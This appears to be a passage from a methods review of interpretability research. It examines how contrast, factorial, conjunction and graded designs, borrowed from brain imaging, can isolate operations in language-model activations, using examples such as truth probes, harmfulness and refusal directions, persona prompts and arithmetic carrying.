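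Poulis and colleagues think the early probes capture polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Polarity alone can't explain the results, because the probes separated true from false statements even among the affirmative ones, which all have the same polarity. Association between the city and country fits better, since the product of truth and polarity, τ·p, equals 1 exactly when the two belong together. *Represented but misread* (2026) draws this conclusion for two base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants). In both models, probes trained on simple statements ranked false negated statements above true ones, but ranked them correctly after fine-tuning.

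Balancing for negation doesn't establish what t_G represents either. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief. To separate the two, researchers would need true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept, and would have to know which of these the model gets right.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

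The contrast between harmful and harmless requests has a similar flaw. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference in activations could reflect the model's assessment of the request, its decision to refuse, or both. Subtraction alone can't show which, and researchers name the result differently. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) subtracts the mean activation for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones and calls the result a harmfulness direction, while others call the same kind of difference a refusal direction.

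Models sometimes accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one that merely sounds alarming. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these exceptions to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. For three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they computed one average activation for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones, then used cosine similarity to check which average the exceptions resembled more.

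The answer depended on where they read the activations. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests mostly resembled other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests mostly resembled other harmless ones. At the last of the fixed tokens, both kinds of request instead grouped by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, this switch appeared only in later layers.

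Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama 2, the average cosine between them was only about 0.1. This is weaker evidence than the grouping because the two directions come from different positions as well as different labels, and even a single contrast might give quite different vectors at two positions. *HARC* (2026) likewise finds that harmfulness and refusal directions separate in certain layers, and reports the same structure in five model families.

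The exceptions are also confounded. They come partly from different collections of prompts than the ordinary cases, and a model may accept some harmful requests because they are milder or less clear. Alarming words probably don't explain the grouping at the end of the request, since the refused harmless prompts contain such words and still group with the other harmless prompts. There is good evidence that the usual contrast mixes at least two things, in proportions that depend on the token at which the researcher reads the activations. It is less clear that either direction represents exactly what its name suggests.

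### What tighter matching costs

These problems suggest making the prompts as similar as possible. Tuomi's results partly support this. When he replaced "The cold dog was" with the average over 100 ordinary English sentences the same length as the target, food words appeared clearly only in the late layers.

But close matching also makes it more likely that both prompts use the operation being studied. The model has to combine an adjective with a noun to interpret either "hot dog" or "cold dog", so the subtraction removes much of that operation and leaves mainly the difference between its results, food and animal. Close matching is therefore more useful for studying what a model has worked out than how it did so.

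Under the additive account, tighter matching isolates the operation better only if it shrinks the unwanted difference by a larger fraction than it shrinks the operation's contribution. In the earlier example with two units, the operation contributed (3, 0) and the unwanted difference (0, 2), so the difference vector had a cosine of 0.83 with the operation's direction. Suppose closer matching reduces the unwanted difference by 90%, to (0, 0.2), but the new baseline performs the operation at 90% of its strength. The difference vector becomes (0.3, 0.2). Its cosine is still 0.83, but it is only a tenth as long, so it is harder to detect.

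Matching the prompts more closely improves the direction only if it shrinks the unwanted difference in activations by a larger factor than it shrinks the difference due to the operation. Researchers can measure part of the reduction in the unwanted difference by comparing the prompts' lengths, tokens and predictions. How much the operation's difference shrinks depends on what the model does with the baseline prompts, and researchers can't learn that by making those prompts look more like the target prompts.

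## Pure insertion: whether adding the operation changes the rest

Suppose a model performs the operation on every target prompt and on no baseline prompt, and the prompts otherwise match. The difference in activations can still misrepresent the operation if performing it changes the rest of the model's computation.

### Two meanings of the term

Researchers use "pure insertion" to mean either that two conditions differ in only one mental operation or that adding an operation leaves the existing ones unchanged. Wiggins and Bhattacharya (2014), in *Mind the gap*, use the first sense. They object that studies comparing sudden insight with step-by-step analysis violate this assumption, because insight also involves getting stuck and then seeing the problem in a new way. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, use both senses in a single paragraph.

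For the method of cognitive conjunction, Price and Friston (1997) require that the process of interest be the only one that differs between the tasks in each pair. But they say that the method doesn't depend on pure insertion, meaning that the added process has no effect on the other processes in the task.

A design can therefore satisfy the first assumption and violate the second. Suppose people see a picture of a dog and either say "yes" or say "dog". Both tasks involve recognising the animal, but only saying "dog" involves finding its name. Someone who has to say "dog" may also inspect the picture more closely. In *Experimental Design*, a set of course slides on analysing brain images, Phillips warns that for this reason a subtraction meant to reveal name retrieval may reveal object recognition instead.

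If close and casual inspection count as different operations, the first assumption fails too. Whether they do depends on how finely one lists the operations, but the difference vector is the same either way. The first meaning of "pure insertion" restates conditions already discussed, so from here on the term has only its second meaning.

### The trouble with cognitive subtraction

The best-known case against pure insertion comes from Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*. Friston and Price (2001), in *Dynamic representations and generative models of brain function*, set out the argument again. It goes roughly like this:

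1. Researchers compare a task with a second task that adds a process, and attribute the difference in brain activity to that process.
2. The attribution is correct only if the added process leaves the existing ones unchanged.
3. The second task contains the old processes, the new process and the integration of the two. Someone who names a picture has to connect what they see with a word.
4. The difference therefore contains the new process together with its interactions with the old ones.
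5. In the brain, these interactions are often too large to ignore.
6. Two tasks can't reveal the interactions, but a factorial design can, because it combines every level of one factor with every level of another.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. The fifth is a factual claim about brains, and Friston and Price give a physiological reason to expect it. The effect of one brain area on another can depend on activity in a third. In people watching moving dots, for example, the estimated effect of one visual area on V5, an area specialised for motion, was larger when part of the parietal cortex was active.

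The 1996 experiment tested the claim directly. Six people, each scanned 12 times with PET, saw either coloured objects or meaningless coloured shapes. In some scans they said "yes" to each picture. In others they named the object or, for a shape, its colour. The two factors were whether there was an object to recognise and whether the person had to retrieve a name.

A region in the left inferotemporal cortex responded more to objects than to shapes only when people had to name what they saw. Someone who ran only the "yes" half of the experiment would have concluded that recognising objects did not activate this region, the opposite of what the naming half alone would have suggested. Moessnang adds in *Experimental design*, another set of course slides, that naming reduced activity in the region when there was no object to recognise.

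Friston and colleagues concluded that the region takes part in retrieving names during object naming, even though retrieval alone does not activate it. One cannot tell from the data which process affects which, because an interaction is a difference between differences and has the same value whether one calculates it as the effect of naming on the response to objects or as the effect of objects on the response to naming.

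The published map of the interaction uses a lenient threshold of 0.05, uncorrected for the number of places tested, and the experiment concerns only one pair of processes. But *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* argues from the case of JB, a patient with a selective impairment of short-term memory, that the logic of subtraction does work for the short-term storage of speech sounds, though it may not for operations involving meaning. Pure insertion probably holds for some pairs of processes and not for others.

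Whether pure insertion holds affects how researchers label a region. In *Imaging neuroscience* (1998), Friston imagines a visual area that researchers call a word-form area because it responds more to words than to strings of false letters. The area might respond to any string of letters, and respond more strongly when the person silently retrieves a pronunciation. Without that retrieval, it might not distinguish words from other strings.

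### Four conditions instead of two

Let x be 1 if some feature of the context is present and 0 if it is absent, and let y do the same for the operation. Write hₓᵧ for the mean activation in each of the four resulting conditions, so that h₁₀ has the context without the operation. Four vectors can describe the four conditions exactly:

hₓᵧ = c + x·a + y·b + x·y·i

Here c is the activation when both are absent, a is the effect of the context alone, b is the effect of the operation alone, and i is the interaction. An ordinary contrast holds the context at 1 and measures only two conditions:

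h₁₀ = c + a

h₁₁ = c + a + b + i

The difference h₁₁ − h₁₀ is b + i. No analysis of these two activations can separate b from i, because adding any vector q to b and subtracting it from i leaves both activations unchanged. The measurements therefore fit every value of b equally well, including zero and the whole difference.

The missing conditions resolve this. Without the context, h₀₀ = c and h₀₁ = c + b, and changing b by q would change h₀₁. The operation's effect alone is therefore h₀₁ − h₀₀, and the interaction is

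i = h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀

If the interaction i is zero, the operation contributes the same thing in both contexts. Sternberg's comparison of four tasks also tests this. Bürger and colleagues found a direction that reverses under negation, which is an interaction between truth and negation.

Friston and colleagues recommend measuring a process by its main effect, which is its average effect over both contexts:

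½[(h₁₁ − h₁₀) + (h₀₁ − h₀₀)] = b + i/2

This is a fairer summary than a single subtraction, but it still includes half of the interaction. The difference also matters outside brain imaging. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* notes that comparing a full treatment with the same treatment minus one component does not necessarily test the component's main effect, because the main effect is an average over all combinations of the other components.

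### A unit that needs both inputs

A unit might output max(0, x + y − 1), meaning it adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and outputs 0 if the result is negative.

| Context x | Operation y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For this unit, b is 0 and i is 1. A researcher who always includes the context sees the output rise from 0 to 1 when they add the operation, and wrongly attributes the whole response to the operation. A second researcher, who always includes the operation and varies the context, would attribute the whole response to the context. The two attributed effects add up to 2, although the unit's output never exceeds 1.

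Varying the operation in small steps would not reveal the mistake. As long as x stays at 1, the output equals y, so the unit appears to track the operation perfectly. A contrast localizer would rank it as highly as a unit that responds to the operation in any context.

Carrying depends on the ones digits in much the same way, because it usually takes two fairly large digits to produce a carry. Of the sums 37 + 45, 32 + 45, 37 + 41 and 32 + 41, only the first requires one. The interaction between the two digits is

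h(37 + 45) − h(32 + 45) − h(37 + 41) + h(32 + 41)

Any effect of having a 7 instead of a 2, or a 5 instead of a 1, cancels here if it doesn't depend on the other number. A component proportional to the answer also cancels, since 82 − 77 − 78 + 73 = 0. In this case, the researcher is looking for the interaction.

This comparison still doesn't isolate carrying, because the tens digit of the answer (8 in the first sum, 7 in the others) again changes with the carry. Even a model that never carried would show an interaction if it stored the last digit as a position on a circle, because the positions of 2, 7, 8 and 3 don't cancel.

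### Where transformers are not additive

The same calculation applies to any part of a network. If f is what the part computes, s is its input, and u and v are two changes to that input, the interaction is

f(s + u + v) − f(s + u) − f(s + v) + f(s)

The interaction is zero whenever f is affine, meaning f multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Additions to the residual stream therefore create no interactions, but three other parts of a transformer can.

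Attention is the first. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes its output as almost linear, and not exactly so because the attention weights depend on the input. To compute the weights, the model gives each available token a score and applies the softmax function, which turns scores s₁, s₂, … into shares that add up to 1:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

An added phrase can weaken the influence of the rest of the prompt simply by attracting attention. Suppose a token divides its attention equally between two earlier tokens, with weights of ½ each. If an inserted token has an attention score higher than theirs by ln 2, it gets a weight of ½ and theirs fall to ¼ each. The two original tokens then contribute half as much as before, although nothing about them has changed.

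Normalisation has a similar effect across units. Before a sublayer reads the residual stream, the model usually rescales the vector. *SOLE* (2025) gives the formula for one common method, LayerNorm, as (X − μ)/σ · γ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates and γ and β are learned constants. Without the constants, LayerNorm changes the first coordinate of (2, −2, 0, 0) to 1.41, because the vector's standard deviation is √2. If an operation adds (0, 0, 2, −2), it leaves the original first coordinate unchanged but raises the standard deviation to 2, so the next sublayer receives 1 instead of 1.41, a 29% reduction.

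The MLP is the third source. In GPT-2, it multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) shows that without the nonlinear function, the MLP would be a single affine map and so could not produce interactions. The unit max(0, x + y − 1) is the simplest kind of MLP neuron.

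Llama-style models have a further source of interactions, because their MLPs multiply two sets of numbers. Suppose both numbers in a product start at 1, and each of two operations doubles a different one. Either operation alone gives 2 and the two together give 4, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the nonlinear function applies to only one of the two sets, called the gate. It reports that removing this function raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only from 41.9 to 43.2. The MLPs were still not additive without it, because the multiplication remained.

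This shows that interactions can arise almost anywhere in a transformer. Their size has to be measured, because a nonlinear function can be nearly linear over the relevant range and the changes between two prompts may be small.

### Personas and tasks

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, took such measurements for prompts that give a model a role and a task. The design has four prompts for each combination:

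| | Baseline task | Chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline persona | As a thoughtful person, give advice to someone facing a difficult decision | As a thoughtful person, write a haiku about Monday mornings |
| Chosen persona | As Karl Marx, give advice to someone facing a difficult decision | As Karl Marx, write a haiku about Monday mornings |

The smaller of two sets pairs four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks, for 12 combinations. The larger set pairs eight personas described at some length, such as a doctor and a chef, with six tasks, including reviewing a software design, for 48 combinations. Xu ran the smaller set on Gemma-2-2B-IT and on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, and the larger set on Gemma and the smaller Qwen.

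If persona and task combine additively, the activation for the full prompt should equal h₁₀ + h₀₁ − h₀₀. Xu ran the model on the full prompt and replaced its activation at one layer and one position with this value. To measure how much the output changed, Xu computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the replacement, over the ten tokens it would normally have produced. A KL of 0 means identical predictions, and Xu uses 0.1 as a rough limit for a harmless replacement. The table gives the median KL for Gemma, which has 26 layers.

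| Personas | Position | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Last token of the prompt | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 | 1.371 |
| Short | First token of the answer | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 | |
| Short | Second token of the answer | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 | |
| Long | Last token of the prompt | | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
| Long | First token of the answer | | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |
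| Long | Second token of the answer | | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.138 |

The additive prediction worked well in the early layers and less well in later ones, especially at the last token of the prompt. On the small set, neither Qwen model's median exceeded 0.12 at any of the three layers tested. On the large set, the smaller Qwen's medians rose from 0.014–0.030 at layer 7 to 0.198–0.279 at layer 20.

The activations were less additive than the outputs. At Gemma's layer 14, at the last token of the small set's prompts, the median cosine between the joint effect of persona and task and the sum of their separate effects was 0.874. The interaction is the difference between those two vectors, so at that cosine its length must be at least √(1 − 0.874²), or 49%, of the joint effect's length. Xu suggests that the next layer's normalisation may remove some of this error, but did not test this. Normalisation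 could remove only an error in the length of the whole activation, not in its direction.

In a second test, Xu listed words and phrases to expect from each long persona, such as "single point of failure" for a software engineer, and checked whether any appeared in 80 tokens of the model's output. At least one did in 16 of 24 cases normally, in 14 with the additive prediction at layer 14, and in only one when the prompt had no persona. Xu takes this as support for the additive prediction, but the test can't show that the prediction preserves the persona, because a listed word or phrase still appeared in 15 cases when Xu subtracted the persona's effect from the same activation.

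This is probably because the persona was still in the prompt, and the model could read it again through attention. The same possibility also weakens the KL results, particularly for early layers, where the model has many layers left to recover from a wrong activation. These results would be more convincing if compared with the KL for a deliberately wrong replacement, such as the activation from the task-only prompt.

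Xu's last experiment removed this way of recovering by replacing the long persona in the prompt with "a thoughtful person". Xu then tested whether inserting activations at the last token brought the model's predictions closer to those for the full prompt. Without any insertion, the median KL divergence from those predictions was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at layer 14 reduced it only to 2.84. Inserting it at several layers at once gave 2.81 at best, and with the widest sets of layers the median was above 3 again.

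Interactions don't explain this failure, because the true activation from the full prompt did little better, at 2.64. A single activation at the end of the prompt evidently carries only a small part of the persona's influence, and the model gets the rest from the persona text as it writes. The near-additivity that Xu found in that activation is therefore only weak evidence about whether the persona changes how the model processes the task elsewhere.

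### Whether approximate additivity is enough

Pure insertion almost certainly doesn't hold exactly in transformers, but a researcher may only need it to hold approximately. If the interaction is perpendicular to the operation's own effect, the cosine between the difference vector and that effect is 0.995 when the interaction is a tenth as long as the effect, 0.89 when it is half as long, and 0.71 when it is equally long.

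Some evidence suggests that effects on a model's output combine almost additively. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) tested this by removing three groups of attention heads in different combinations. An additive formula explained 57.2% of the variation in the effects, and adding every interaction term raised this only to 57.8%. The two formulas made nearly identical predictions, but both left over 40% of the variation unexplained. Removing heads is also not the same as adding an operation through a prompt.

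Effects that add in the activations may also not add in the output, and vice versa. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies the factorial logic to performance, subtracting the baseline and the separate effects of format, persona and urgency from the result of a combined prompt. This score can show an interaction even if the activations add perfectly, for instance when two prompt changes alter the model's answer only in combination. Xu, by contrast, found sizeable interactions in the activations but small effects on the output.

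A steering vector that contains b + i may be exactly what a researcher needs if they apply it only in the context that produced it. In another context, the i part may be useless or harmful. Selecting units is riskier because, even if interactions are small on average, a few units that respond only to the combination could fill the top of a localizer's ranking.

Steering vectors can be hard to combine even when the traits they represent don't interact. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that vectors for separate traits can cancel or reinforce one another when summed. Those for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45 at one layer, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. But overlapping vectors can still add exactly, and they show an interaction only if the model's activation for the combined traits differs from the sum.

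Additivity at one layer also doesn't guarantee additivity at the next. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to study this. It takes the difference in activations between a statement that a link in a network is present and a statement that it is absent, then adds this difference at layer 12 under two task instructions. The change at layer 12 is the same in both cases, so if later components respond to it differently, the interaction must have arisen after that layer.

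### What four prompts still assume

A factorial design can measure an interaction only if each factor changes what the researcher intends. Phillips points out that people in the naming experiment may silently name an object even when they only have to say "yes". Suppose they do so at a fraction r of full strength, that they never silently name the shapes, and that recognition and naming don't interact. Naming aloud then adds b for shapes but only (1 − r)·b for objects, which gives an apparent interaction of −r·b.

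In a region that naming activates, silent naming would therefore produce a negative interaction. Friston and colleagues found a positive one, so silent naming is unlikely to explain it. Another flaw could explain it: people named objects in one condition and colours in the other, and finding the word "dog" may be a different operation from finding the word "red". A region that retrieves only the names of objects would then show the reported response to objects during naming, even if recognition did not interact with a retrieval process common to both conditions.

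Xu's factors have a related limitation because they change the persona or task without adding an operation. "A thoughtful person" is also a persona, and giving advice is also a task. The results are therefore evidence about whether the effects of personas and tasks are additive, but only indirect evidence about what happens when a model has to perform an extra step.

A two-by-two design also tests for interaction with only one factor. If the operation interacts with something that all four prompts share, such as an instruction to answer briefly, that interaction becomes part of b and doesn't affect i. Similarly, if having to name things made people look more closely at every picture, whether of an object or a shape, the interaction would be zero and the extra looking would count as part of naming.

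## Designs with more than two conditions

A two-by-two design measures how an operation interacts with one other factor. Extra conditions can also relax the other assumptions behind a subtraction. Researchers can compare one target with several baselines, look for what several contrasts have in common, or vary how much of the operation the prompts require.

### Several baselines for one target

The difference in activations between "hot dog" and "cold dog" includes temperature as well as food. To reduce such unwanted differences, Tuomi compares "hot dog" with several baselines, such as "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog", and averages the difference vectors. None of the baselines is edible, so edibility stays in the average. He expects the differences related to anger, size and being a pet to average out.

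This relaxes the requirement that nothing else differ. Each baseline can differ from the target in its own way, as long as the other baselines don't differ from it in the same way. With K baselines, averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the average baseline:

(1/K) Σⱼ (h(t) − h(bⱼ)) = h(t) − (1/K) Σⱼ h(bⱼ)

Averaging three baselines shrinks a feature found in only one of them to a third of its size, but doesn't remove it. If each baseline adds a different feature, and the three features are orthogonal and equal in length, their average has √3/3, or about 58%, of the length of one feature.

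Averaging doesn't shrink a feature that all the baselines share. An angry dog, a small dog and a pet dog are all animals, so the average still contains food minus animal. Both parts affect the model's prediction. Tuomi moved the "cold dog" activation in Phi-2 towards "hot dog" along separate directions at layer 20, and measured how much of the probability on food and animal words went to food. Making the activation more food-like gave 3%, making it less pet-like gave 1%, and doing both gave 98%. A researcher who called the averaged vector "edibility" would overlook the animal part.

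Peculiarities of the target don't shrink either. Every pair includes the word "hot", so replacing "cold" with other adjectives removes the effect of coldness from the activation difference but leaves the effect of heat. To reduce that effect, a researcher would also have to vary the target, for instance by comparing "Welsh rabbit", a dish of melted cheese on toast, with "brown rabbit" and "wild rabbit".

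Tuomi also checked whether the direction depends on the baseline. He subtracted the activations for "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog" from the activation for "hot dog", and the five difference vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.84. He concludes that they reflect the compound's identity and not temperature or emotion. But the vectors would be similar anyway, because all five include the same "hot dog" activation. If the target and the baselines differed from a common centre by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the cosines would be 0.5. If the target were twice as far from the centre as the baselines, they would be 0.8. The high cosines could therefore just mean that the "hot dog" activation is unusual, for whatever reason.

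The average is still easier to read than a single pair. At the word "dog" in Pythia-1.4B, it raised the best food word from rank 17 to rank 3, and the list included "sandwiches" and "lunch". In Qwen2.5-1.5B the best food word rose only from rank 60 to rank 20. Tuomi explains that averaging removes unrelated material without strengthening the food component, so food makes up a larger share of what is left. He also estimates the share of a vector's squared length that a token's direction needs before it stands out from chance:

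f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the number of units at one layer. For Phi-2 the threshold is 0.89%. The averaged vector in Pythia reached about 1.3 times Pythia's threshold, while the one in Qwen stayed below Qwen's threshold.

The target must still require the operation, and the model must still not perform it on the baselines. If the model does perform it there, at an average strength of r, the average difference keeps only 1 − r of it. Pure insertion must also hold, because every difference includes the target's interactions.

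Adding more baselines can't isolate carrying, because a prompt with a carry always differs from one without it in the tens digits or the answer. For "37 + 45 =", the baseline "32 + 45 =" has the same tens digits but a different answer, while "32 + 50 =" has the same answer but different tens digits. Averaging the two baselines leaves half of each confound, and no other weighting removes both.

### What several contrasts have in common

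In *Cognitive conjunction*, Price and Friston proposed a different way to cope with imperfect baselines. The method uses two or more pairs of tasks that share one processing difference, and identifies brain areas that are active in all the comparisons. They tried it on retrieving the sound of a name. Whether people named words, objects, letters or colours, activity rose in the left thalamus, parts of the left temporal and frontal lobes, and the middle of the cerebellum.

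Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, state what the method requires. The tasks in a pair may differ in many processes, provided that only the process of interest differs in every pair. For a single unit in a language model, write its difference in contrast j as

dⱼ = b + eⱼ + iⱼ

where b is the operation's own effect, eⱼ is the effect of everything else that differs, and iⱼ is the operation's interaction with that context. A conjunction keeps the unit only if every dⱼ is reliably above zero. It rejects a unit that responds to an unwanted difference in one contrast only. Averaging could keep such a unit if that one response were large enough.

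The method relaxes the requirement that nothing else differ, but every target must still involve the operation and every baseline must still lack it. The method also assumes that the operation is the same in each contrast. If finding the word "dog" and finding the word "red" use different processes, a conjunction of object naming and colour naming will miss both.

Price and Friston's claim that conjunction doesn't depend on pure insertion is only partly true. A unit might not respond to the operation itself (b = 0) but respond whenever the operation occurs together with something that all the targets and baselines contain, such as an instruction to answer. The interaction is then positive in every contrast, so the conjunction keeps the unit. Price and colleagues are more careful on this point, recommending conjunction for the problem of choosing baselines and a factorial design for interactions.

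Unwanted differences also remain if they occur in every contrast. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives the example of an experiment in which people smelled disgusting or pleasant scents and, in a separate scan, watched videos of others smelling them. The anterior insula was active in both contrasts, which the experimenters took as evidence that smelling and watching share some processing of disgust. Odour alone can't explain the result, because one contrast used videos. But the disgusting scents were also less pleasant in both contrasts, so the region might respond to any kind of unpleasantness.

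Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing contrasts that share little besides the operation. *Dissociating neural representations of multiple learned sensorimotor mappings* combined runs that shared only one component, because a single contrast mixed motor planning, execution and the processing of a visual target.

To conclude that a unit responds in both of two contrasts, a researcher has to find each contrast significant separately. In brain imaging, researchers once commonly tested instead whether the smallest of several statistics was larger than expected if none of the contrasts had any effect. With two independent contrasts and a 5% threshold, each contrast then needs only p < 0.22, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. A unit with a huge effect in one contrast and none in the other would pass this test 22% of the time.

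### Shared units for grammatical agreement

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025) compares the units that many contrasts select. The researchers used a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Three groups of phenomena involve agreement: between subject and verb ("the dog barks"), between determiner and noun ("these dogs"), and between a pronoun and the word it refers to ("the girl hurt herself"). For each phenomenon, the researchers ran a contrast localizer on seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and kept the top 1% of units. They counted how many units the sets shared.

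| Sets compared | Units in common |
|---|---|
| One phenomenon, two halves of its sentence pairs | 63–95% |
| Phenomena within one type of agreement | 23–69% |
| Phenomena from different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and altered word meanings | 13% |
| Agreement and other grammatical phenomena | 6–8% |
| Two random sets | 1% |

All the figures are averages over the seven models. The highest overlap, 86%, was between two phenomena that both involve number agreement between determiner and noun. One set of pairs changes the noun and the other changes the determiner, so units that merely react to a particular changed word can't easily explain an overlap that large.

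The row on altered word meanings weakens the case for a shared agreement operation. For this control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The 13% overlap is a little lower than the overlap between types of agreement, which the researchers take as a sign that the agreement units respond mainly to syntax. But it is also about twice the overlap with other grammatical phenomena, so much of what the types of agreement share could be a response to words that don't fit, whether the problem is grammar or meaning. The comparison is rough, because each control set mixes sentences from all 67 phenomena.

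Grammatical agreement in other languages gives some evidence against an explanation based on particular words. In Gemma-3-4B, the units for agreement in English overlapped by 10% on average with those for Russian and by 2% with those for Chinese. But different languages can also share a response to unexpected words.

The baseline also limits what we can learn from these units. A model probably relates the subject to the verb in "the dog bark" just as it does in "the dog barks", so subtracting the activations for one from those for the other removes most of that process. The difference is more likely to reflect detection of a violation. The researchers acknowledge that grammatical processing involves more than detecting violations.

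They also tested whether the units affect accuracy. Setting the units for a phenomenon to zero lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. When they instead set the units to the average activation over all units in the model, the losses were 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, so the gap shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1. They didn't separately remove the units that different types of agreement share, so these results don't show what the shared units do.

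### Shared units for beliefs and implied meaning

*On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026) uses conjunction to look for units involved in theory of mind, then tests whether pragmatics, understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, also depends on them. Its localizers use 1,400 texts, 100 per condition, which GPT-5 wrote, modeled on materials from earlier brain-imaging studies. One set has two kinds of target story, about false beliefs and about desires that may not match events, and four kinds of control: outdated photographs or documents, descriptions of people, descriptions of other things, and mechanical causes.

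The simple localizer pools the targets, pools the controls and calculates one t-value for each unit. The conjunctive version compares each kind of target with each kind of control and keeps the smallest result:

mᵢ = minⱼₖ t(i; Tⱼ, Cₖ)

Here Tⱼ is one kind of target and Cₖ one kind of control, so unit i has eight t-values in this set. A strong response to false beliefs can't make up for a missing response to desires. The two localizers shared 0.50 of their units in this set and 0.66 in another, which contrasts deceptive and ironic remarks with literal and meaningless ones. Pooling may therefore select many units because of only some of the comparisons. But the conjunctive selections were less stable across different parts of the data, and removing those units did not have a clearly different effect on performance from removing the pooled ones.

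These figures compare two ways of selecting units from the same stories. The researchers used ablation in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to infer that theory of mind and pragmatics share units. They didn't calculate how many. Across all models and localizers, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on both kinds of task slightly more than removing control units did. The controls were units whose activations hardly differed between conditions, which avoids the flaw in Jamaa and colleagues' "bottom" units. Two of the four sets of stories accounted for most of the extra loss in accuracy.

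This suggests shared machinery, but the machinery may not be specific to reasoning about minds. In the 13 models the researchers tested further, removing the units did similar damage to entity tracking, which here meant remembering which box contains which object. A story about moved keys also requires keeping track of objects. The researchers accept that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on this ability. They also couldn't show that removing the units hurt performance on pragmatics more than on general language tests.

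The texts about deceptive and ironic remarks probably have a confound of their own. Each text includes a question about whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, and the researchers read the activations just before the answer. The right answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" in the target conditions and "literal" or "meaningless" in the controls. A unit that prepares the answer could therefore pass all four comparisons without helping to work out what the speaker meant. This would explain why the selected units cluster in the last layers, and perhaps why removing them didn't have the expected effect, a result the researchers call puzzling.

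### Varying how much of the operation is needed

A graded design, the kind of contrast by degree that Caplan finds easier to interpret, varies how much of the operation the prompts require. Three sums that differ in a single digit at each step could serve for carrying:

| Sum | Carries | Total of the digits in the question | Answer | Total of the digits in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 456 | 0 | 21 | 579 | 21 |
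| 128 + 456 | 1 | 26 | 584 | 17 |
| 178 + 456 | 2 | 31 | 634 | 13 |

Write h(n) for the mean activation over sums with n carries. The average change per carry is ½(h(2) − h(0)), and the departure from a straight line is

h(2) − 2h(1) + h(0)

If the second carry changes the activation exactly as much as the first did, that rules out some explanations. A unit that only signals whether the sum contains any carry would go from 0 to 1 and stay at 1, and a unit proportional to the answer would rise by 5 and then by 50.

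However, a linear trend would not show that the model carries, because the total of the digits in the question also rises in equal steps, from 21 to 26 to 31. A unit that responds to digit size would show a linear trend too. Sums can be chosen to keep this total constant, but the total of the digits in the answer then varies. For example, the digits in 123 + 456, 128 + 406 and 154 + 146 all add up to 21, and the sums require zero, one and two carries. Their answers are 579, 534 and 300, whose digits add up to 21, 12 and 3. Each carry replaces a ten in one column with a one in the next, which lowers the answer's total by 9, so no set of sums can vary the number of carries while keeping both totals constant.

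Sums probably also get harder as the number of carries increases, so a unit whose activation rises with the number of carries might be tracking the model's uncertainty or some general response to harder problems. The researcher could select sums that the model answers correctly and with equal confidence however many carries they involve, or add sums that are hard for another reason, such as length. If activation follows the number of carries rather than difficulty, difficulty can't explain the trend. Even then, the unit might represent the number of carries without helping to perform them.

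The two carries in 178 + 456 may also be different operations, since one comes from the ones column and the other from the tens column, and a model might handle each column separately. Including the prompt 173 + 456 = 629, which has a carry only from the tens column, would help test this. If the model uses the same process for both columns, changing 123 to 128 should shift the activations in much the same direction as changing 123 to 173, apart from the effects of the changed digits.

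The token position where activations are read matters here as well. A model that writes its answers digit by digit starts them with 5, 5 and 6 for the three sums in the table. The carry from the ones column in 128 + 456 doesn't affect the first digit, so the model may not compute it until it has begun to answer. The pattern across the three sums at the last token of the prompt could therefore be 0, 0, 1 even if the model carries correctly every time.

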